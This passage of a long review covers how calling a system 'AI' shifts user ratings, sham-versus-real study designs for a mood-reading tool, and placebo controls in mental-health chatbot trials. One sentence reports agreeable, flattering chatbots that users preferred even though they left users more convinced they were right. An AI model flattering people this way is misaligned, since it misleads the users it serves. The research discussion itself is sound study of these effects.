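The students' task, clicking back and forth between two targets, relied on Fitts' law, which relates the time a movement takes to its difficulty. For a target of width W at distance D, the difficulty in bits is

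ID = log₂(2D / W)

Dividing this difficulty by the movement time gives throughput, a combined measure of speed and accuracy. Throughput was 5.54 bits per second with the normal mouse, and 5.57 and 5.60 with the AI versions. For a target eight times as far away as it is wide, which has a difficulty of four bits, even the larger gap would save only about eight thousandths of a second per click.

Workload ratings didn't differ significantly either. Usability averaged about 83 out of 100 for both the normal mouse and the predictive AI, but 73 for the body-sensing AI. One statistical test found a significant difference in usability, but another test, better suited to the data, did not. If the difference is real, it may be due to the nuisance of keeping one hand still on a sensor rather than to the label.

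The researchers chose the number of participants to detect medium-sized effects, so smaller ones could easily have escaped them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one in Kloft and colleagues' reaction times, a paired comparison would need about

(2.8 / 0.12)² ≈ 544 people.

The results make a large benefit from the label unlikely, but they are compatible with a small one.

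Von Felten and colleagues also didn't use a questionnaire to ask whether the AI had worked. In interviews, most students said they had noticed its support, and some called the predictive version "smoother" or "faster". One wondered whether they had just become more practised. If the researchers had asked students to rate the AI versions' accuracy, the ratings might have been high, even though those versions made the mouse no easier to use.

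The results so far can be separated by outcome:

| Claim | Expectation before use | Rating after use | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game adapts to player (Denisova and Cairns) | Not reported | Immersion and perceived adaptation higher | Self-rated only, no clear difference |
| Puzzles respond to mistakes (Kosch and colleagues, first experiment) | Higher | Own performance and perceived adaptation higher | No clear difference |
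| AI reads stress (same experiment) | No clear difference | Perceived adaptation higher, own performance no different | No clear difference |
| AI reads stress (second experiment) | Higher | Own performance higher | No clear difference |
| AI adjusts pace of letters (Kloft and colleagues) | Higher | Estimated score higher | Very small gain, uncertain |
| AI assists mouse (von Felten and colleagues) | Higher | Workload and usability no clear difference | No clear difference |

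### "AI" compared with other labels

Most of these experiments compared a promise of AI help with no help, so a promise of help from another source might have raised expectations just as much. Kloft and colleagues suggest comparing their fake AI with a system that a human operator supposedly controls, which would show how much of the effect depends on the AI label.

Von Felten and colleagues describe two experiments that varied the name more directly. Markus Langer and colleagues found that people considered the same system more complex and competent when it was called "AI" than when it was called something like "computer". But in some situations, the AI label made the system seem less fair and less trustworthy. Leffrang and Mueller called an ordinary statistical model "AI", which changed people's perceptions of it but not how much they followed its advice. So the label has some effect of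 its own, though not always a favourable one. The investment predictions described earlier fit this, since people found AI more convincing than astrology but not detectably more convincing than a personality test.

Labels can also affect how people compare AIs. In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, Klesel and Messer (2026) offered 365 people in Britain a choice of two chatbots, one labelled with five stars for performance and the other with three. For 173 of the participants, the page also showed an energy grade, F for the five-star chatbot and B for the three-star one. Both chatbots secretly used the same model, GPT-4o mini.

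Of the people who saw the energy grades, 68 chose the efficient model and 105 chose the other. The efficient model's users were less satisfied (median 5.33 against 6.00) and rated its quality lower (5.00 against 5.33). Both groups wrote a similar number of prompts, of similar length.

The researchers call this a placebo effect, but people chose their own label. Those who accepted a three-star model to save energy may already have been more critical of AI, and might have rated either option lower. Randomly assigning people to the two labels would have ruled this out. The energy grade also came with a lower star rating, so there is no reason to conclude that people think less of a model because it is efficient. If the label did affect their ratings, it was most likely because they had read that the model was worse.

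### AI labels that lower ratings

People trust some kinds of content less when it is labelled as AI-generated. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. The label lowered a headline's perceived accuracy, whether the headline was true or false and whether a person or an AI had written it. The researchers attribute this to people assuming that AI had produced the headline without human involvement.

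In the first study in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people also rated medical advice as less reliable and less empathetic if they thought it came from an AI instead of a human. Both ratings fell by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. People rated advice supposedly from a human working with AI no higher than advice supposedly from AI alone. The label didn't affect how easy they found the advice to understand.

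Emotional support is closer to what mood tools do, because a supportive reply has to show some understanding of how the other person feels. Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, tested the label's effect on such replies in nine studies with 6,282 participants. People described emotional situations and received replies that an AI had written, but the researchers told some of them that a human was responding. Those people found the replies more empathetic and supportive than the others did, and reported more positive emotions and fewer negative ones.

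The difference was largest for replies that emphasised sharing the person's emotions and caring about them. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) note that people see AI as unable to truly feel, care or be emotionally invested in a relationship, which may explain this result. People may find "I'm so sorry, that must hurt" empty when they think an AI wrote it, even if they would find it sincere from a person.

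Real AI replies can be good enough to make up for the disadvantage of an AI label. *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), by Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak, compared AI and human replies. According to USC Marshall, the researchers' business school, AI offered better emotional support, but people felt less heard when they learned that a message came from AI. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* summarises the study as finding that AI and human replies made people feel equally heard when accurately labelled. The review *AI-Generated Empathy* describes the same conflict in the wider research, where people rate AI's words as more empathetic but rate words lower if they think AI wrote them.

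A newer study, *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026), found a weaker effect. Participants rated relationship advice written by humans or GPT-4, with true or false labels saying who wrote it. In the first experiment, the label made no significant difference to any rating among the 641 people analysed. But the researchers had excluded 288 others who couldn't correctly recall their instructions, so they made the labels more obvious and repeated the experiment with 500 people.

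This time, the AI label lowered ratings of the advice's overall quality from 3.91 to 3.60 out of 5. It also lowered agreement that the author "seems to experience similar emotions or situations", from 3.41 to 3.08. It had no significant effect on agreement that the author "seems to detect the emotional state of the advisee", the statement closest to mood reading. A small effect is possible, because the result (p = 0.04) narrowly missed the researchers' strict threshold of 0.01. The actual author mattered much more, with GPT-4's advice averaging 4.17 on the emotion-detection statement and the human advice 3.50.

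Participants in this study judged advice meant for someone else, which may explain why they cared less about its source than people who had shared their own troubles did. The researchers had also chosen texts that earlier readers found especially human, so the AI-written advice may have been unusually believable when labeled as human-written.

### Where a label has room to work

In most of these results, a label seems to move ratings towards what people already believe about that kind of source, and to matter most for qualities they can't easily judge. People expect AI to help with puzzles and pointing, so the label raises their expectations for those tasks. They doubt that AI can care about anyone, so the label makes a sympathetic reply seem less sincere.

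After use, the label had no clear effect on whether people found a mouse awkward or a piece of medical advice clear, which they can tell from their own experience. It mattered more when they judged whether medical advice was reliable, whether a writer shared their feelings, or whether a random game world had adapted to them, which they can't easily tell. Detecting someone's emotions falls somewhere in between, because readers can see in a reply whether its author has understood the situation.

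Immersion fits the pattern less well, since players presumably know how absorbed they were. Denisova and Cairns suggest that players may have thought harder about the game because they were trying to work out how it was adapting. If so, the claim changed the experience itself as well as how players judged it. The pattern also comes from comparing very different studies after the fact, and none of the researchers set out to test it.

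Most of these tasks differ from mood reading. A puzzle has a correct answer, a click hits or misses, and a sympathetic reply offers comfort as well as a judgment of someone's feelings. A mood gauge gives only the judgment, which its user can partly check. The pattern suggests that calling the gauge AI would make little difference to someone who is sure she had a terrible day, and more to someone who can't decide whether she is tired or sad. It also suggests that the false claim that the gauge was responding to people's writing may have mattered more than the word "intelligent" on the E-meter's page. Similarly, a simple rule about mistakes persuaded Kosch and colleagues' participants at least as well as a neural network did.

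## How to test whether users can tell a working system from a sham

To find out whether users can tell a working system from a sham, researchers need to test both on similar people, with the same description. Experiments that change only the description, such as those by Kosch and colleagues, can't show whether people would have noticed if the system had really worked. The E-meter studies can't show this either, because they differed in too many ways.

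### What a rating can tell a designer

A single rating of 5 out of 7 can't show how much of the score comes from accurate readings and how much from the system's description, its design or the user's wish to be kind.

Satisfaction is an even worse measure of accuracy. Stanford (2026) reports that users who asked for advice about other people preferred agreeable chatbots, even though these chatbots left them less empathetic and more convinced that they were right.

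Asking users whether a tool helped them has the same weakness. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in Britain talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, people who had followed the personal advice rated its benefit about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who hadn't. The control group showed the same difference for advice about hobbies, so the higher ratings aren't good evidence that the personal advice worked. Well-being at that point also didn't differ detectably between the two groups.

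Ratings can still help a designer choose between two screens that display identical readings, because any difference in ratings must come from the screens or from chance. Written complaints can also reveal real flaws in the model, as when an E-meter user objected to the weight it gave the word "mad". But a designer who wants to know whether the readings are right needs a measurement that doesn't depend on the user's overall impression.

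### Developers who felt faster

Programmers' impressions of how much AI helps them can differ from its measured effect. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied 16 experienced developers for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The developers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly allowed or disallowed AI for each one. The developers expected AI to cut task time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

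The developers also supplied the measured times, by reporting how long they had spent on each task, so their records of single tasks contradicted their own overall impression. This suggests asking users of a mood tool about individual readings as well as its overall accuracy.

The developers knew when they were using AI, so the trial can't show how much their belief in it affected their work. Their tools, mainly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, are also long out of date. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that newer tools cut task time by 18% for ten of the original developers and by 4% for 47 new ones, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true benefit is probably larger, because 30% to 50% of developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and others refused to take part.

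People's own estimates are now much higher. In a later survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had increased the value of their work, possibly because they knew that earlier estimates had not matched the measurements. The follow-up can't show whether the threefold figure is right, because it lost many of the people and tasks that AI was likely to help most. A company that waits too long to test its mood app against a sham could have the same problem, because its keenest users may refuse to give up the real readings.

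### Four groups and one order of questions

A study of a mood tool could randomly assign each participant to real or sham readings, and to a description that either mentions AI or doesn't. Both descriptions should promise the same thing, for example "An AI estimates how positive you feel" and "This gauge estimates how positive you feel". If the description without AI were vaguer, the two would differ in what they promise as well as in whether they mention AI.

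All four groups would then follow the same steps:

1. Participants read the description and rate from 1 to 7 how accurate they expect the tool to be.
2. They write about an event from their week, with no gauge on the screen.
3. They record their mood from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive).
4. The software displays a reading on the same scale and stores it.
5. Participants record their mood again, then rate the reading's accuracy from 1 to 7.
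6. They estimate how often in ten tries the tool agrees with people about whether they feel good or bad. They earn a bonus if they come close to its actual record.
7. They say whether anything seemed suspicious, and the researchers explain the deception.

Expectations need a separate question because they can rise without any change in experience, as they did for the mouse in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*. Steps 3 and 4 give the researchers a mood report that the reading can't have influenced and a record of the reading that doesn't depend on anyone's memory. The bonus gives people a reason to state what they believe, whereas they lose nothing by giving a generous accuracy rating.

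Step 3 may make participants judge the reading more strictly than ordinary users would, because they have just committed to a number. The researchers could skip this step for a random quarter of participants and check whether those participants give higher ratings.

### What each explanation predicts

The four explanations for favourable ratings predict different results. These invented averages show what each would produce if it were the only one at work:

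| Explanation | Real, "AI" | Real, plain | Sham, "AI" | Sham, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users defer to AI | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Readings match by chance | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Readings change feelings | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Ratings mean little | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

If users defer to AI, their ratings depend on how the tool is described, not on its readings. If they check the readings against their moods, the real tool should get higher ratings under either description. The sham should also get high ratings from people whose reading happened to be close to the mood they recorded in step 3.

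If readings change how users feel, some users would come to feel what the sham displayed, which would narrow the gap between the real tool and the sham. Researchers can check for this by comparing each user's two mood reports. A sham reading has no connection with the user's mood, so if users' second reports tend to move towards the sham readings, the readings probably caused the change in their answers.

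The averages alone can't always show which explanation is right. An "AI" description may be a stronger hint about which answer the researchers want, so politeness could produce the pattern in the top row. People might also defer to any software, whatever its label, which would make all four averages equal. The estimates in step 6 help with both problems. People who believe the sham works should expect it to agree with users perhaps seven or eight times out of ten, while people who are only being polite have a financial reason to say five.

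Real results will probably be a mixture. For example, the description might matter only to people who recorded a neutral mood, which would fit the earlier evidence that labels influence users most when they are unsure.

### How many people the study needs

The number of people needed in each of two groups is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the ratings and δ is the difference that the researchers want to detect. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance test, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. For a one-point difference and a standard deviation of 1.5,

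n = 2 × 7.84 × 2.25 / 1 ≈ 35.3,

or 36 people per group and 144 in total. Some of them will give careless answers. If the researchers had to drop as many people as Springer and Whittaker did in their larger study (26 of 100), they would need to recruit about 49 per group. They should decide whom to drop without knowing which group each person was in.

With 36 people per group, combining the two descriptions gives 72 people with real readings and 72 with sham ones, enough to detect a difference of 0.7 points. Testing whether the "AI" description makes people worse at telling the two apart is harder because it means comparing one difference with another. The study could detect only a change of at least 1.4 points in the gap between real and sham. Detecting a one-point change would take 71 people per group.

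The test for changed feelings needs fewer people. With 72 people seeing sham readings, the study could detect a mood shift of about 17% of the way towards the reading, well below the 40% or so estimated earlier for the random E-meter. This assumes that random readings are spread evenly over the seven points and that people's moods otherwise change by about a point between the two reports.

### How accurate the working version is

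Whether one point is a realistic difference depends on how good the real tool is. If moods and readings follow bell curves with the same standard deviation s, and the correlation between them is r, the average gap between them is

2s × √((1 − r) / π)

In the 2018 study of the working E-meter, accuracy ratings fell by 1.74 points for each point of gap. Combining that figure with an s of 1.5 gives these predictions:

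| Correlation with mood | Average gap | Advantage over a sham in accuracy ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (sham) | 1.7 points | None |
| 0.5 | 1.2 points | 0.9 points |
| 0.8 | 0.8 points | 1.6 points |

A model that explains a quarter of the variation in mood, as the 2018 one did, has a correlation of 0.5, so users might rate it just under one point higher than a sham. The true advantage could be smaller, since the 2018 study probably overstated how closely ratings followed the gap. If ratings fell only half as steeply, the test would need about 190 people with real readings and 190 with sham ones.

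The 2018 model and the 2024 language models that Li and colleagues tested are out of date, so a team running the study now should use a current model and calculate its accuracy from the mood reports in step 3.

If users rate the real tool no higher than the sham, they may be unable to recognise accurate readings, or the tool may not have produced any. To rule out the second possibility, the researchers need to show that the tool's readings correlate highly with the earlier mood reports.

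### The difference to report

Suppose that two companies test their apps this way, with 72 people using each version:

| | Working version | Sham version | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App A | 5.6 | 5.4 | 0.2 | −0.3 to 0.7 |
| App B | 4.8 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 0.9 to 1.9 |

App A would do better in an ordinary user survey because its working version scores 0.8 points higher than App B's. But App A's users liked the sham almost as much, so most of that score doesn't come from accurate readings. App B's users clearly noticed when the readings were fake. If accuracy is what matters, the number to publish is the difference between the real and sham versions' scores, along with the working version's measured accuracy.

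Subtracting the sham's score from the real version's removes the effect of general courtesy, except near the top of the scale. On a 7-point scale, someone who gives the sham a 7 can't rate the real version higher, so if users like the app a lot, the difference between the two versions could look smaller than it is.

### Choosing the sham

The result also depends on what the sham displays. Random readings are easy to produce, but they may look odd for reasons unrelated to accuracy. For example, a real model might rarely give readings near the ends of the scale, while a random one does so regularly. Users could then tell the two apart without knowing whether either was accurate.

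Another participant's readings avoid this problem because they have the same range as the real ones. They also contain some information about people in general. Dana, from the earlier example, marked 70% of her days as good. Labels from a stranger with the same proportion of good days would agree with hers

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%

of the time, compared with 50% for a coin. This makes the test harder but more useful, since the real tool has to do better than readings meant for someone else.

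A constant "good" would agree with Dana most often, on 70% of days. She might not become suspicious for several days, though a live gauge that never moved would fool nobody. Researchers can calculate how often a constant reading would have been right without showing it to anyone, so they can use their participants to test a more informative sham. Another participant's readings are probably best for the main comparison, while random readings are better for testing whether extreme readings change people's moods.

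Researchers who test treatments want a sham that everyone believes in, so that patients in both groups expect the same benefit. *Development of a Sham Smartphone App for Opioid Use Disorder* describes a trial run in which all but one participant thought the sham app was an active treatment. A test of a mood tool instead measures whether people recognize the sham, so researchers should fix broken buttons and confusing wording but shouldn't keep adjusting the readings until nobody objects.

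### Misleading people about their own moods

A false mood reading could do harm by leading someone with depression to think she is fine, or by giving a worried person another reason to worry. Researchers should therefore keep the study short, exclude people at risk, and tell all participants where to find support.

Participants can agree in advance to some deception. In *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, the consent form warned people that the researchers might mislead them about parts of their treatment. All participants could learn at the end who had written their feedback, but only about 20% wanted to know. A mood study should explain the deception to everyone, because someone who skips the explanation may go on believing something false about herself. Even then, the explanation might not completely undo the effect of a disturbing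 reading.

Researchers could avoid most of the deception by showing each person two readings, her own and a stranger's, and asking her to pick the one based on her writing. People who guessed would be right half the time. With 85 people, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a true success rate of 65%. This is the most direct test of whether users can tell real readings from fake ones. But people who know that one reading is fake will look harder for mistakes than ordinary users do, so this test can't replace the four-group study for finding out what people believe when they have no reason to be suspicious.

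### Shams in trials of mental-health software

Researchers in human–computer interaction have recently started to promote placebo controls. At the field's CHI conference, Villa, Welsch and Denisova (2024) offered a workshop, *Evaluating Interactive AI*, on how to include them in studies. In *Reporting and Reviewing LLM-Integrated Systems in HCI*, Felix Navarro, Syriani and Arawjo (2026) interviewed 18 researchers who had built systems with language models, and found that reviewers increasingly expect technical evaluations as well as user studies. A technical evaluation can show that a tool doesn't work, but not whether its users would have noticed.

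Mental-health researchers use shams more often. *Magnitude and Moderators of Depressive Symptom Improvement in Digital Placebo Arms* (Hosono, Tsutsumi and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 blinded trials with a digital placebo, involving 5,680 people. In 17 trials, the sham replaced the active part of the program with something neutral, such as general health information. Seven removed the active part, five used an unrelated activity, and one used a weaker version of the treatment.

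Depression scores in the sham groups improved by 0.44 standard deviations on average. The shams may not have caused all of this improvement, because people often join a trial when they feel especially bad and would have improved anyway. *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials* (Druart, Faria and colleagues, 2026) calls any change after a sham a "placebo response" and reserves "placebo effect" for the part caused by mechanisms such as expectation. It warns that chatbot trials often use controls much less engaging than the chatbot, which can inflate the chatbot's apparent benefit.

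Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes a trial in which people with depression who used the chatbot Therabot had a 51% average reduction in symptoms. Participants reported trusting it about as much as a mental-health professional. But the trial compared Therabot with a waiting list rather than a sham chatbot, so it can't separate the effect of what the chatbot wrote from the effect of having something new and promising to use.

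Trials with closer comparisons have had more modest results. In *Effect of AI-Based Natural Language Feedback on Engagement and Clinical Outcomes*, Sekizawa and colleagues (2026) gave 793 Japanese adults one of two versions of an online therapy course. An animated character responded to what people wrote with sympathy and advice in one version, and only with neutral replies such as "Uh-huh" in the other. Both groups read that the course used "the latest technology", so they had the same reason to expect it to work. The AI feedback made people more likely to keep taking part each week, but the researchers found no significant difference in depression. The trial appears to date from around 2015, based on its ethics approval number, so its result is weak evidence about current chatbots, but its sham is still a good model for testing them.

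In *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with newer technology when they compared their company's therapy app with a digital workbook containing the same lessons. People opened the app 2.4 times as often and spent 3.8 times as long on it, but anxiety and depression improved about equally in both groups. Anyone who judged the app by usage would have greatly overestimated its advantage.

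A general chatbot can also be a demanding comparison. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, assigned 147 people to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or no treatment for three weeks. Both chatbots reduced scores on one of two depression questionnaires compared with no treatment, and neither did detectably better than the other. Talking to ChatGPT may itself help, so it isn't a sham. The trial therefore tested whether the therapy features added any benefit, and it was too small to rule out a moderate one.

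The Swedish trial of feedback for social anxiety comes closest to the four-group design. The 176 participants in its feedback groups got written comments from either a therapist or a language model, and the researchers told them, truthfully or not, which had written them. Neither the real source nor the stated one had a detectable effect on their anxiety. However, each group had only about 44 people, and only slightly more than half of the participants completed the final anxiety questionnaire. People who got no feedback improved about as much, so the comments may have made little difference regardless of who wrote them.

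At the end, 92 participants rated who they thought had written their feedback, from 0 (certainly an AI) to 100 (certainly a human):

| Real source | Told it was human | Told it was AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 58 | 30 |
| AI | 35 | 22 |

The researchers' statement moved these ratings by about 20 points on average, and the real source moved them by about 16. Patients could therefore partly tell who was writing to them, even when the researchers had misled them. They gave these ratings only after nine weeks of treatment, so some may have guessed from how much better they felt.
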